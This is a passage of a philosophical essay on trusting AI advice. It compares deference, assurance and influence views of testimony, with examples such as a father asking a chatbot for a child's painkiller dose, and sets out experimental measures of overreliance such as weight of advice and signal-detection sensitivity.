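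### Cues of authority as evidence

In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that even apparently thoughtless deference is often a response to evidence, and that people who reject climate science or vaccines typically respond rationally to the evidence they have. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises the argument, the fact that people in one's community believe something is higher-order evidence for it. Most people who accept climate science have not assessed the data either. They defer to those around them, as the sceptics do, but live in an environment with better information.

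Levy applies the same reasoning to nudges, small changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices. Grundmann's *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* describes nudging as steering people by triggering automatic mechanisms, without giving them reasons, and argues that it can also be applied to beliefs. Levy's *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) contends that well-designed nudges do give reasons. When someone puts an option first, for example, people take this as an implicit recommendation. Levy later cites the advantage that candidates gain from their position on a ballot paper, which is significant only among voters who have no other basis for choosing. He says this is what one would expect if voters treated the order as weak advice from someone they know little about.

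But a weak influence with no evidential value could produce the same pattern, since any real information might overcome it. If a lottery decided the order of the names, being listed first would be no evidence in a candidate's favour (a likelihood ratio of 1). Voters who favoured the first name would then have given the order more weight than their evidence warranted, unless they had reason to think that somebody had chosen it. To test Levy's explanation, one could tell voters about the lottery and see whether the first name's advantage disappeared.

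Philosophers also disagree about what kind of evidence cues provide. Dutilh Novaes, in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, observes that Levy's notion of higher-order evidence seems to differ from those in the existing literature. This objection doesn't show that cues aren't evidence, because a hearer can still ask how much more often a cue accompanies true claims than false ones, whatever kind of evidence she calls it.

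Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield raise a more serious objection, accusing Levy of endorsing uncritical deference. They describe the leader of a doomsday cult who predicts the end of the world and, when it fails to arrive, invents an explanation. His followers surely ought to trust him less. Levy (2025) replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that he has never defended uncritical deference. People automatically consider whether a speaker is competent, whether he has a motive to mislead them, and how plausible his claim is.

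However, Levy rejects the rule that people should heavily discount a speaker who seems to be explaining away a failure. Climate sceptics follow that rule when they accuse scientists of switching from "global warming" to "climate change" because of cold weather. Levy thinks that a layperson who believes she has found a serious flaw in expert testimony should usually conclude that she is mistaken, and should never decide otherwise without consulting experts.

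This is good advice if laypeople see apparent flaws almost as often in sound testimony as in unsound testimony. An apparent flaw would then be very weak evidence of error, and a hearer who ignored it would not be uncritical in the sense used here. But the advice would also help keep a follower in the cult if the leader had impressive credentials and the follower recognised only his colleagues as experts. Levy replies that conspiracy theorists usually lack real markers of expertise, and that many people who profess bizarre theories don't believe them. This seems right about many conspiracy theories, but it doesn't cover the sincere follower of a well-credentialled leader. Levy can still say that she is rational but misled, since he accepts that rational deference sometimes produces false beliefs.

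Cues can also lead people to distrust reliable speakers. In *Due deference to denialism*, Levy (2019) argues that when a debate becomes deeply political, simply asserting a claim may signal that the speaker is unreliable. A scientist who says that the climate is warming may lose the trust of the people she most needs to persuade.

Even if Levy is right that people treat cues as reasons, others can exploit this. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged, but that those who design nudges can use this reasoning to lead people towards the designers' own ends. Someone who puts on a white coat to sell useless pills manipulates his customers by exploiting their sensible habit of trusting doctors, even though they may not be irrational to trust him.

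### Letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons

Suppose the nurse knows that a pharmacist is more reliable about doses than she is. According to the pre-emption view, she should adopt his verdict and set her own reasons aside. This differs from the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes, because she could do this and still keep questioning whether the pharmacist deserves her deference.

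The main case for pre-emption is the track-record argument, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) attributes to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. The argument is that if an authority is reliably more accurate than a hearer, the hearer will do best by believing whatever the authority believes, because giving weight to her own reasons risks making her less accurate.

For example, suppose the pharmacist is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the nurse about 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 34% of questions, and the pharmacist is right in about four out of five of those disagreements. If the nurse always adopts his answer, she is right 90% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she is right only 80% of the time.

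But someone who weighs evidence well combines it rather than choosing at random. Suppose a pharmacist recommends ten milligrams, and he is nine times more likely to do so if that dose is right than if it is wrong. The nurse then sees a warning on the patient's wristband that is twenty times more likely to be there if the dose is wrong than if it is right. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 9 / 20, or 0.45, and she should be less confident in the dose than she was before she had either. If she ignored the wristband because the pharmacist is usually right, she would be ignoring the stronger evidence.

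A defender of pre-emption can reply that the pharmacist may have already known about the warning and taken it into account, in which case the nurse would be counting it twice. The disagreement is partly about how well people can tell what an authority has overlooked. A hearer who could tell perfectly would do at least as well by weighing everything as by deferring, but one who is overconfident in her own reasons might do better by leaving them out. How reliable advice must be to be worth following at all depends on how often the hearer would be right without it.

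### Artificial epistemic authorities

Lange asks whether AI systems could have the kind of authority that the pharmacist has. He adopts Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority as someone who is much better placed than another person to achieve some goal in a domain, such as forming true beliefs about doses. The other person must also correctly believe that the authority is able and prepared to help her achieve that goal. Some philosophers add that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange takes the apparent existence of AI authorities as a reason to reject that requirement.

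He gives several reasons for thinking some AI systems qualify. They already provide information and advice as human experts do, and in some narrow areas they are more accurate. They can find patterns in data that no person could, so their relationship to users is roughly that of experts to laypeople. Like human experts, they often reach conclusions by reasoning that outsiders can't follow.

If such authorities exist, the track-record argument seems to apply to them too. Lange calls the resulting view *AI Preemptionism*, which holds that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. He thinks the view is especially tempting because some systems don't get tired and may lack certain human biases. He also suggests that they operate without social or economic pressures, but this is more doubtful because the companies that build and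 sell them have commercial interests.

Lange then argues that three familiar objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. The first is that authorities are fallible and may overlook something the layperson knows. An AI system's success may make it seem infallible, and its opacity makes it hard to see what it has considered, so users may wrongly assume that it has taken their reasons into account. They would then defer to it more completely than to a human expert.

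The second objection is that pre-emption can trap people in communities with bad authorities. Someone who has replaced all her own reasons with a leader's verdicts has no basis for questioning him. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because algorithms can shape what users see without their noticing. He adds that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt and that their reasoning isn't accessible, so users lack the usual signs that an authority is failing. This is too sweeping for current chatbots, many of which hedge and set out steps of reasoning. But these features help users only if hedges are more common in wrong answers than in right ones and the steps reveal where an answer went wrong.

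The third objection is that pre-emption separates people from their own reasons and gives them nothing in return. A doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnosis may not know which features of the scan it relied on. If she also stops considering her own medical reasoning, she has a diagnosis but no understanding of why it is correct. The objection is about understanding more than accuracy, so it might not trouble a patient who only wants to know whether he has cancer, but it matters a good deal to a doctor who has to notice when the system is wrong.

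Lange's alternative is a *total-evidence view*, on which the user should combine an AI system's output, which may carry great weight, with her own reasons. He says she should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated; there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors; a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it; or she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise, she should defer.

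Lange claims several advantages for this view. Experts who must watch for these conditions are less likely to lose their skills, and the need for someone to watch is an epistemic reason for human oversight, in addition to the moral ones. The view also explains why it can be reasonable to distrust a system that has not proved reliable.

However, the four conditions are closer to pre-emption than the definition suggests. If none of them holds, the user adopts the system's verdict, as she would under pre-emption. On a thorough total-evidence view, she would weigh her own reasons every time, including those the system has probably considered. Lange's rules may still be more practical, because people can watch for a few warning signs more easily than they can calculate likelihood ratios.

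### Applying the four conditions

Suppose a father asks a general-purpose chatbot how much liquid painkiller to give his three-year-old son. He first needs to know whether the chatbot has been validated for questions like his. A radiologist using a tool tested only on adults' chest X-rays can see that it hasn't been validated for a child's X-ray. But a chatbot answers questions about medicine, tax law and football in the same format, and its answer may not show the father which of these subjects it has been tested on.

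He would also struggle to tell whether the chatbot keeps making errors. Suppose he has checked ten of its answers and found them all correct. A chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time would still have about a 35% chance of passing that check. Most of his ten questions may have been about recipes, and the company may have changed the chatbot since.

A conflicting authority is easier to find. He can read the leaflet in the box or call a pharmacist. But he will discover a disagreement only if he looks for one, and he may not look if the chatbot's answer has satisfied him. Asking a second chatbot would be quicker but less useful, because two systems trained on similar text may make the same mistake. Collins and colleagues point out that the combined weight of several witnesses depends partly on how independent their information is.

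The father is in the best position to supply new evidence. He knows that he didn't mention his son's weight or the cold syrup the boy had at lunchtime, so he can add these facts and ask again, as Lange recommends. But he will think to mention the syrup only if he knows that it might contain the same painkiller, and a parent who needs to ask about the dose may well not know that.

An ordinary user can therefore apply two of the conditions with some effort, but needs information from people who have tested the system to apply the other two. Lange accepts that his standards are demanding and that few current AI systems meet them. He thinks some medical imaging tools come close, because they do a narrow task, have undergone rigorous clinical validation, and allow clinicians to question odd results. A general-purpose chatbot that has not met these standards is not an artificial epistemic authority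 in his sense, so the father has no reason to defer to it by default. Its answer may still be good evidence about the dose, but the father can't judge how good without knowing how often the chatbot gets children's doses wrong.

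## The view that a speaker's word is a reason but not evidence

On the deference view, the father should treat both a chatbot's and a pharmacist's answers about his son's painkiller as evidence, though the pharmacist's is probably stronger. On the assurance view, the pharmacist also gives him a reason that no instrument could, by taking responsibility for the dose being right.

### A photograph and a person's word

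Suppose a nurse starting her shift wants to know whether a patient fell during the night. She might find a photograph of him on the floor beside his bed, or a colleague might tell her that he fell. The photograph supports the claim whether or not anyone meant her to see it, but she has to work out for herself what it shows, since the patient may only have been looking for his slippers. The colleague's words support the claim only because he presents them as true. If he were reading aloud from a training exercise, the same words would give her no reason to think anyone had fallen.

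In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran developed this contrast from an idea of the philosopher Angus Ross. In *Problems of Sincerity*, Moran (2005) describes the speaker's responsibility: a person who tells somebody something accepts the burden of explaining and justifying it if asked. Someone whose belief merely shows in his face has not accepted that burden, and may not know that he has the belief. Moran compares this with an apology. Even when someone's remorse is obvious, the person he hurt may still want to hear him say sorry, because in saying it he owns up to the remorse and addresses it to her.

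Believing a speaker, in this sense, is narrower than believing what he says. Peter Graham's review of Moran's *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a man who says in a strong Scottish accent that he is Scottish. A listener who is convinced by the accent believes the statement without believing the man. Similarly, when the nurse accepts a dose because of a stranger's deep voice, his vouching for the dose plays no part in her belief.

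Moran has a further argument that telling cannot be evidence. A footprint or a cigarette butt loses its value as evidence once a detective learns that somebody left it there to make him believe something. Speakers choose their words for that purpose, so their words, if they were evidence, would be tainted too. Graham replies that it depends on why someone planted the clue. If the colleague left the photograph on the desk so that the nurse would know about the fall, it is no worse as evidence. This reply seems right, but it doesn't remove the difference in responsibility. If the patient was in fact looking for his slippers, the nurse can't complain that her colleague told her he had fallen, because the colleague only left a photograph.

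Defenders of the view also appeal to how people respond when their beliefs are challenged. If a doctor asks the nurse why she thinks the patient fell, she can answer that her colleague told her, and the doctor can then question him. Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* calls this "epistemic buck-passing" and reports the claim that evidence-based views can't explain it, because a person who draws a conclusion from evidence has to defend it herself. A supporter of the deference view could answer that it makes sense to send the doctor to whoever knows most about the fall, even if that person has promised nothing.

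### The eavesdropper

Suppose a porter behind the curtain hears the colleague tell the nurse about the fall. The colleague gave him no assurance, yet he seems to learn about the fall just as well as she does. Critics of the assurance view, including Jennifer Lackey, conclude that the assurance did nothing to support the nurse's belief. Defenders of the view have given replies that are incompatible with one another.

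Some hold that the nurse and the porter have different reasons. According to Benjamin McMyler, whose account Nickel summarises, a speaker offers his authority only to the person he addresses. A bystander can use the words as evidence but can't rely on that authority, much as someone who overhears a promise can't demand that the speaker keep it. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, defends a similar distinction with the example of a woman who tells a man that it is noon. If he sees no reason to believe her, he slights her, unless his only doubt is about her watch. A passer-by who ignored the same remark would not slight her. Hinchman concludes that telling someone something invites them to trust the speaker, and that they can accept or decline.

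The example shows that the speaker and the man she addresses can wrong each other in ways that don't involve the passer-by. But this doesn't clearly make the man's belief about the time better supported than the passer-by's, since the speaker can be wrong about the time even if disbelieving her would slight her.

Moran replies instead that the porter and the nurse get the same reason. On Graham's reading, only the nurse has the right to complain if the colleague was wrong, but both hearers know she has this right, so both can expect him to have good grounds for what he said. Graham compares this with a speed limit. Only the police can enforce it, but other drivers can also expect most cars to keep roughly to it.

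Moran's reply meets the objection but makes an assurance look much like evidence. Drivers who count on the speed limit predict other people's behaviour from the penalties those people face. Graham notes that many philosophers use "reason" and "evidence" interchangeably, and that in their terms an assurance is a distinctive kind of evidence.

Ordinary opinion offers McMyler some support. Nickel cites a 2015 study by John Turri suggesting that people don't normally think an eavesdropper may pass a challenge back to the speaker. But Nickel suggests this may reflect norms of privacy, because it is intrusive to demand a justification from someone who was talking to somebody else. If so, the finding doesn't show that the eavesdropper's belief is less well supported.

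### Why a commitment should make a claim likelier to be true

A liar can give their word as easily as an honest person, and a careless person can give it sincerely. For this reason, Nickel says that a verbal guarantee alone doesn't improve the hearer's position. Graham observes that Moran says little about how hearers come to know what speakers tell them, because he is mainly concerned with what it is to believe a speaker.

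Other philosophers, including Paul Faulkner and Sanford Goldberg, answer that speakers take more care over what they assert because they know that hearers may hold them to account. Suppose that the nurse's colleague names ten milligrams 90% of the time when it is the right dose. When it is the wrong dose, he names it 20% of the time if he is thinking aloud, but only 5% of the time if he is vouching for it, because he checks first. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5 for his casual remark and 18 for his assurance. If the nurse began with a probability of 0.2, the casual remark should raise it to about 0.53 and the assurance to about 0.82. If he never checks, his assurance is no stronger evidence than his casual remark.

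This explains why people value assurances, but a supporter of the deference view can accept all of it. The assurance helps because it makes the speaker less likely to say something false, and the nurse needs some reason to think it has this effect on her colleague.

Hinchman, in later work that Nickel discusses, tries to show that assurance adds something. Henrik can't smell his leftovers and wonders whether they are safe to eat. He has a brain-wave detector that accurately reports that Serena believes they are. But he has just had food poisoning and may need a stricter standard than hers, so he may still be unable to conclude that he should eat them. If Serena tells him that the leftovers are safe, she takes responsibility for meeting his standard. This is an advantage over reading her mind, but it helps Henrik only if she considers his needs before she speaks.

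Fraud raises a different problem. In 2011, Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, was found to have based much of his research on fraudulent data. His colleagues had believed him without the checks that would have exposed him. The deference view might also excuse them, since he was well trained, journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to lose. Nickel objects that the assurance view seems unable to recommend more checking, because a colleague who insists on verifying a claim has stopped taking the speaker's word for it. Nickel thinks that science requires a good deal of such checking and should therefore give assurance a smaller role.

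### Experiments on commitment and belief

Psychologists can test whether hearers respond to a speaker's commitment. Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, tested how belief changes when a speaker says "I saw that" or "somebody told me that". A speaker who claims to have seen something can't blame anyone else if it turns out to be false, but one who repeats hearsay can.

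The first experiment analysed answers from 427 people recruited online. In one story, a basketball fan misses a game and asks his two brothers who won. Both say that the Lakers beat the Celtics, but they give different scores. Each brother claims to have seen the game, claims that somebody told him the result, or states the result without saying how he knows it. Participants rated how much they believed each speaker on a scale from 1 to 6. They then learned that the Celtics had won, and rated how much they blamed each speaker for misleading them.

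Averaged across the stories, participants' belief was 1.75 points higher when the speaker claimed to have seen the event than when he reported hearsay, and their blame was 1.57 points higher. Compared with a plain statement, hearsay lowered belief by 1.73 points and blame by 1.54. The difference between "I saw that" and a plain statement was only about a quarter of a point on each measure, and only the difference in blame was statistically significant. Two further experiments found that people often take a plain statement about a particular event to be a first-hand report, which may explain why the difference was so small. When Mahr and Csibra allowed for this, claiming to have seen the event did increase both belief and blame.

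Participants also blamed a speaker more if they had believed him more. Blame did not detectably depend on how likely they had thought the statement was before they knew who made it. This fits the idea that people believe a speaker to the extent that he commits himself, but Mahr and Csibra point out that participants could instead have blamed a speaker because they had believed him. People might also discount hearsay simply because each retelling can introduce errors.

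Even if commitment produces belief, that doesn't show that commitment is a special kind of reason. Mahr and Csibra themselves treat commitment as a signal of how much the speaker would bet on being right, and a hearer can use that signal as evidence. The findings are also about people describing particular events, whereas a chatbot mostly answers general questions in plain statements. These experiments can't show whether users hear a commitment in those statements.

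### Reasons for trusting and reasons for wanting to trust

A person may have good reasons to want to trust somebody that have nothing to do with whether he is trustworthy, such as helping a team work together or sparing a friend's feelings. In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) argues that no one trusts for these reasons, and that the more a person has to rely on them, the less she trusts.

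Hieronymi discusses a drama exercise in which a student falls backwards for the group to catch. A student who doubts that the others will catch her can still decide to fall, because refusing would spoil the exercise. Hieronymi calls this entrusting, and distinguishes it from full trust, which includes believing that they will catch her. A friend accused of a serious mistake at work might likewise ask to be believed when she says she is innocent. Her feelings are a reason to act as if she were innocent, but they don't bear on whether she is. Someone who somehow made herself believe it for the sake of her friend's feelings would have to admit she had no grounds for the belief, and would lose it if she were rational.

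The same argument applies to a hospital that urges its nurses to trust a chatbot because it saves time. The time saved is a reason to use the chatbot, and perhaps to act on its answers where errors would be harmless, but not to believe that a particular answer is right. The hospital could therefore increase the nurses' reliance on the chatbot without giving them any grounds for trust.

Hieronymi also denies that a good track record is enough for trust. Someone who believes a friend only because the friend's statements have usually been accurate is treating the friend "like a good thermometer", an image Hieronymi credits to Moran. If the friend turns out to be wrong, the hearer will be disappointed but can't feel betrayed. On this account, much of what the deference view recommends is a sensible use of evidence but doesn't amount to trusting the speaker.

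### Whether an AI system can give its word

Nobody thinks a thermometer or a climbing rope has promised anything. A chatbot is harder to classify because its answers have the form of telling. It replies to the father's question in full sentences, and may add that it is certain or apologise for an earlier mistake.

On Moran's account, a speaker can give his word only if he is conscious of what he is doing and recognises what kind of reason he is offering. A chatbot can produce a justification on request, but it is doubtful that it meets Moran's other conditions.

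*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies, because it does not take responsibility for what it says. The people who wrote its training text may have vouched for what they wrote, and the paper allows that this history can support a model's answer, but only if the corrections that kept the text true to the facts survive data selection and training. It predicts that training will preserve general patterns in what people say more consistently than it preserves who said something or what later counted against it. The nurse can refer a doctor to her colleague, who can refer him to the chart. If the prediction is right, a chatbot's answer will often have no such chain of sources. A chatbot that links to a dosing table gives the father somewhere to take his question, but then the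 table's publisher is vouching for the dose.

A chatbot's statements about itself need similar care. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) found that the standard wording of chatbots' denials of consciousness was almost absent from the text used in the first stage of training but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst argues that such a statement can be evidence about the system only if, roughly, its words refer to the state they seem to report and that state helped to cause them. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot says "I am certain" only because that phrase appeared in its example dialogues, it gives the father no evidence about the dose.

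If AI systems can't give assurance, a father who takes a chatbot's word about a dose as he would take a friend's makes a mistake even when the dose is right, because he relies on a commitment nobody has made. He could instead treat the answer like a thermometer reading, provided he had reason to think it accurate. Two fathers might therefore accept the same answers, and only one of them would be at fault.

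Others think that a system's performance matters more than its ability to make commitments. On Lange's functional account, a system with no beliefs can be an authority if it is much better placed than its user to get the answer right. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes a related defence of the claim that computers can make assertions, which emphasises that people gain knowledge from computers' verbal output. A supporter of the assurance view can accept that, since people also gain knowledge from thermometers. The dispute is over what is missing when an accurate source can't answer for what it says. A pharmacist who vouches for a dose has reason to ask how much the child weighs. A developer could train a chatbot to ask the same question, and the father would then get this benefit of assurance without anyone having vouched for the dose.

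### Whether a company can stand behind the answer

The company that developed the chatbot, or the hospital that provides it, might take responsibility for its answers instead. People already rely on printed dosing tables this way, because the publisher can vouch for them. But a publisher's editors can read every line before publication, while normally nobody at the company reads the chatbot's answer before the father does. Moran holds that a speaker gives assurance for the particular claim he makes, and a company can hardly do that for a sentence it has never seen.

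The company could promise in advance to take responsibility for whatever its chatbot says, as a manufacturer guarantees a kettle. The father would then have someone to hold to account, and the company would have a reason to reduce errors, so he could treat the guarantee as evidence that the answers are reliable, as the deference view recommends. If the company instead tells customers in its terms of use to verify important answers themselves, it has declined to take responsibility for those answers. A pharmacist who checks the chatbot's answer and tells the father the dose does give him an assurance, but he is then trusting the pharmacist rather than the chatbot.

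## How to measure whether acceptance is uncritical

A father who accepts a chatbot's answer about a painkiller may have followed its explanation, remembered that it had been right before, felt that it had given him its word, or been too tired to think about it. A researcher can't tell which by watching him give the medicine, so they have to change one of these factors at a time and see whether people's acceptance changes.

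### Changing the reasons or the speaker

People who accept an answer because of the reasons given for it should accept it less often when the reasons are missing or bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses data from several experiments on advice from AI systems. In one of these, from 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw only the system's verdict. Others also saw a heatmap over the words of the review, which was supposed to explain the verdict, but for one group the heatmap was random.

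If the influence view is right, removing an answer's explanation or replacing it with a bad one should make little difference to acceptance, as long as the speaker remains impressive. But the same result is possible on the deference view, because someone with good evidence that a source is reliable doesn't need an explanation from it. On that view, acceptance should drop only if the bad explanation is a sign that the source is unreliable. On the assurance view, acceptance should depend on whether somebody vouches for the answer, with or without an explanation. Unchanged acceptance therefore can't distinguish influence from reasonable deference. A drop is also hard to interpret, because removing an explanation removes a polished paragraph that may have impressed readers. Substituting a bad explanation of the same length and tone avoids this problem, but only if readers know enough to see that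 it is bad.

A researcher can also keep the advice the same and change its stated source. In another experiment that Berger and colleagues used, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions needed a biopsy. The researchers told some of them that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a group of their peers.

All three views allow a respected name to raise acceptance, but they differ about what happens once people learn that the two sources are equally accurate. The deference view predicts that the names will stop mattering, while the influence view predicts that the more impressive name will keep its advantage. The assurance view also allows a human adviser to keep an advantage over a machine, but only if he has vouched for the answer. If he was thinking aloud, and was just as accurate when he did so, the advantage should disappear.

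Participants may not believe a researcher who tells them that two sources are equally accurate. If they don't, a lasting difference in how readily they accept each source's claims is weak evidence of uncritical trust. Asch's objection to the prestige experiments also applies, because people may interpret the same statement differently depending on who makes it. For example, "take it easy for a few days" may mean one thing from a surgeon and another from a chatbot. Questions with a single numerical answer reduce this problem because the answers are less open to interpretation.

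### Changing the signs of reliability

Uncritical trust, as defined earlier, is acceptance that doesn't vary with the available signs of reliability or error, so the most direct tests vary those signs. One method is to plant errors. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. They randomized which questions it got wrong so that those wouldn't be systematically harder than the others.

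Someone whose trust is uncritical will accept right and wrong answers equally often, but so will a careful person who has no way to tell them apart. For example, one test question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot answered either 2009, which was correct, or 2000, and few people could tell from the answer alone whether it was right. To distinguish uncritical people from careful ones, a researcher needs to include some errors that a careful person could notice, such as a tenfold dose, and some that they could not.

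The influence view predicts that people will accept even visible errors from a speaker who is impressive enough. The deference view predicts that they will reject an answer when the evidence of error outweighs the speaker's record, so they may still accept many errors from a source that is usually right. The assurance view makes a less definite prediction, because a hearer who thinks someone has taken responsibility for an answer may feel entitled to stop looking for mistakes.

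Planting errors also makes the adviser unusually unreliable. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, as were four of the eight medical answers in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). A participant whose own chatbot is right 95% of the time has no reason to expect so many errors, and may rely on the experimental chatbot as she does on her own, where doing so works well. The method also requires questions with settled answers. Yazan and colleagues asked which country has the most forest per person, and the correct answer later changed from Suriname to Guyana.

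Another method is to vary the adviser's record while keeping the answers the same. On the deference view, acceptance should rise and fall with the record, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. On the influence view, a bad record should reduce acceptance of an impressive speaker's answers less than is warranted. On the assurance view, a record is also evidence, but a hearer who relies on it alone is treating the speaker like a thermometer. If this view is right, a mistake the speaker vouched for should damage trust more than an equally surprising mistake by an instrument.

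People who respond weakly to an adviser's record may not have understood it. Those who learn the record from experience also need many trials, since a poor adviser can easily do well over a few. A strong response doesn't show that people examined any particular answer, because they may have decided at the start how much to trust the adviser and accepted everything after that.

### Changing what people can answer or lose

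Most experiments make people choose an answer, so a participant who knows nothing about a question has to guess or follow the advice. If she can say "I don't know", the researcher can see whether advice moves her from suspending judgement to giving an answer. On the influence view, a fluent reply could move her even when she knows that the source is no better than chance. On the deference view, the reply should move her only if the source is reliable enough. On the assurance view, another person's word could also move her, but she should treat a chatbot's reply only as evidence.

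Whether people choose "I don't know" depends on how the researcher scores it. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" earns nothing, people should answer only when they are more than 75% sure. If wrong answers carry no penalty, they should always guess. Some studies allow uncertain answers but then count them as wrong. In an experiment on news headlines that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT 3.5 gave no definite verdict on 65% of the true headlines. The original researchers counted these replies as wrong, which put its accuracy at 52%. A colonoscopy study likewise counted doctors' "uncertain" diagnoses as wrong, so its results did not distinguish doctors who suspended judgement from those who made a mistake.

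Researchers can also raise the stakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of advice from AI systems and notes that people weigh the effort of thinking against what they gain by it. They are less likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it could mean sending an unprofessional email to a boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. It can be sensible to check less when less is at stake. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, checking an answer against a perfectly reliable table is worthwhile only when a mistake would be more than twenty times as bad as the effort of checking.

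The deference view predicts that people will check more as the stakes rise. The assurance view suggests that they will look for someone who can answer for the advice, such as a pharmacist. On the influence view, the speaker should keep some influence over people, though higher stakes might make them think hard enough to resist it. If people accept fewer wrong answers when more money is at stake, they evidently could have spotted some of the errors at lower stakes but didn't make the effort. If they accept just as many, they may have been under the speaker's influence or unable to spot the errors. The stakes may also have been too small to matter, as they may have been in the study by Yazan and colleagues, which paid ten pence per question.

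### Measuring how much people accept

*Overreliance* is accepting incorrect advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct advice. Researchers usually report each as a rate. If a person accepts 8 of an AI system's 10 wrong answers and rejects 9 of its 90 right ones, her overreliance is 80% and her underreliance is 10%.

When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

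weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a nurse guesses that a patient weighs 60 kilograms, a colleague says 80, and she settles on 75. She moved 15 of the 20 kilograms toward her colleague's estimate, so she gave it a weight of 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the estimate and 1 if she had adopted it.

The best weight for a person to give an adviser's estimate depends on how accurate they both are. If their errors are independent, equally large on average and not biased in either direction, she should move halfway to his estimate. If her errors are instead typically twice as large as his, she should give his estimate a weight of 0.8. Pre-emption would require a weight of 1. An average weight can also mislead, since a group in which everyone moves halfway has the same average as one in which half the people adopt the advice and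 half ignore it. When the first estimate matches the advice, the weight can't be calculated.

### Telling good advice from bad

High overreliance can mean that people accept nearly everything or that they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates the two. Its measure of discrimination is called *sensitivity*, or d′:

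d′ = z(acceptance of correct advice) − z(acceptance of incorrect advice)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is zero. A second measure, the *criterion*, describes how ready they are to accept advice in general:

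c = −½ [z(acceptance of correct advice) + z(acceptance of incorrect advice)]

A negative criterion means that people lean towards accepting advice, and a positive one that they lean towards rejecting it.

Suppose two groups answer questions with two options each, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the question right. Group A accepts 90% of an AI system's correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones. Its d′ is about 0.44 and its criterion about −1.06. Group B accepts 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.05 and a criterion of zero. Group B is much better at telling good advice from bad, but whether it gets more questions right depends on the AI system:

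| How often the AI is right | Group A's score | Group B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.5% | 70% |
| About 71% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 55% | 70% |

With the most accurate system, which is right 95% of the time, Group A gets 85.5% of the questions right by accepting correct advice (0.95 × 90%) and another 1% by rejecting incorrect advice (0.05 × 20%). Group B rejects most of the incorrect advice, but there is little of it, and the group also rejects 30% of the correct advice.

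Someone who accepted every answer would score 95%, higher than either group, with an overreliance of 100% and a d′ of zero. On the theory's usual assumptions, Group B could beat that score only by accepting nearly all of the right answers and about 99% of the wrong ones, and it would gain only about 0.02 percentage points. Following wrong advice therefore does not by itself show that someone was irrational. It is a fault only if the hearer had evidence that should have led her to do something else.

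When the system is right only half the time, Group A's readiness to accept advice lowers its score. But if Group A became neutral and its d′ stayed the same, its score would rise only from 55% to about 59%. Most of its disadvantage comes from its difficulty telling which answers are wrong, which a general warning to be more careful wouldn't help with.

Real participants can make the opposite mistake and be too reluctant to take advice. In the ten main datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who disagreed with the AI system adopted its answer in about 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, almost the same as Group A's, which means the participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. Their criterion was about +0.63, which reflects their reluctance to take advice of either kind.

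The best criterion depends on the AI system's accuracy and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes that people who use an automatic detector should be more willing to report a signal when the detector has reported one, which means that being influenced by a machine is part of using it well.

Scores for individual people are less dependable than scores for groups. If a person accepts three correct answers out of three, the rate is 100% and z is infinite. A common remedy, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add half to the number accepted and one to the number of questions, which turns three out of three into 87.5%. With this correction, someone who judged three right and three wrong answers perfectly would have a d′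 of only 2.3, and changing their mind about one answer could lower it a good deal.

### Agreement that owes nothing to the adviser

Group B's figures could also arise if its members never looked at the AI system's answers and answered the questions themselves with 70% accuracy. They would then agree with 70% of the system's correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones by coincidence. A d′ of 1.05 might therefore reflect careful use of the advice or no use of it.

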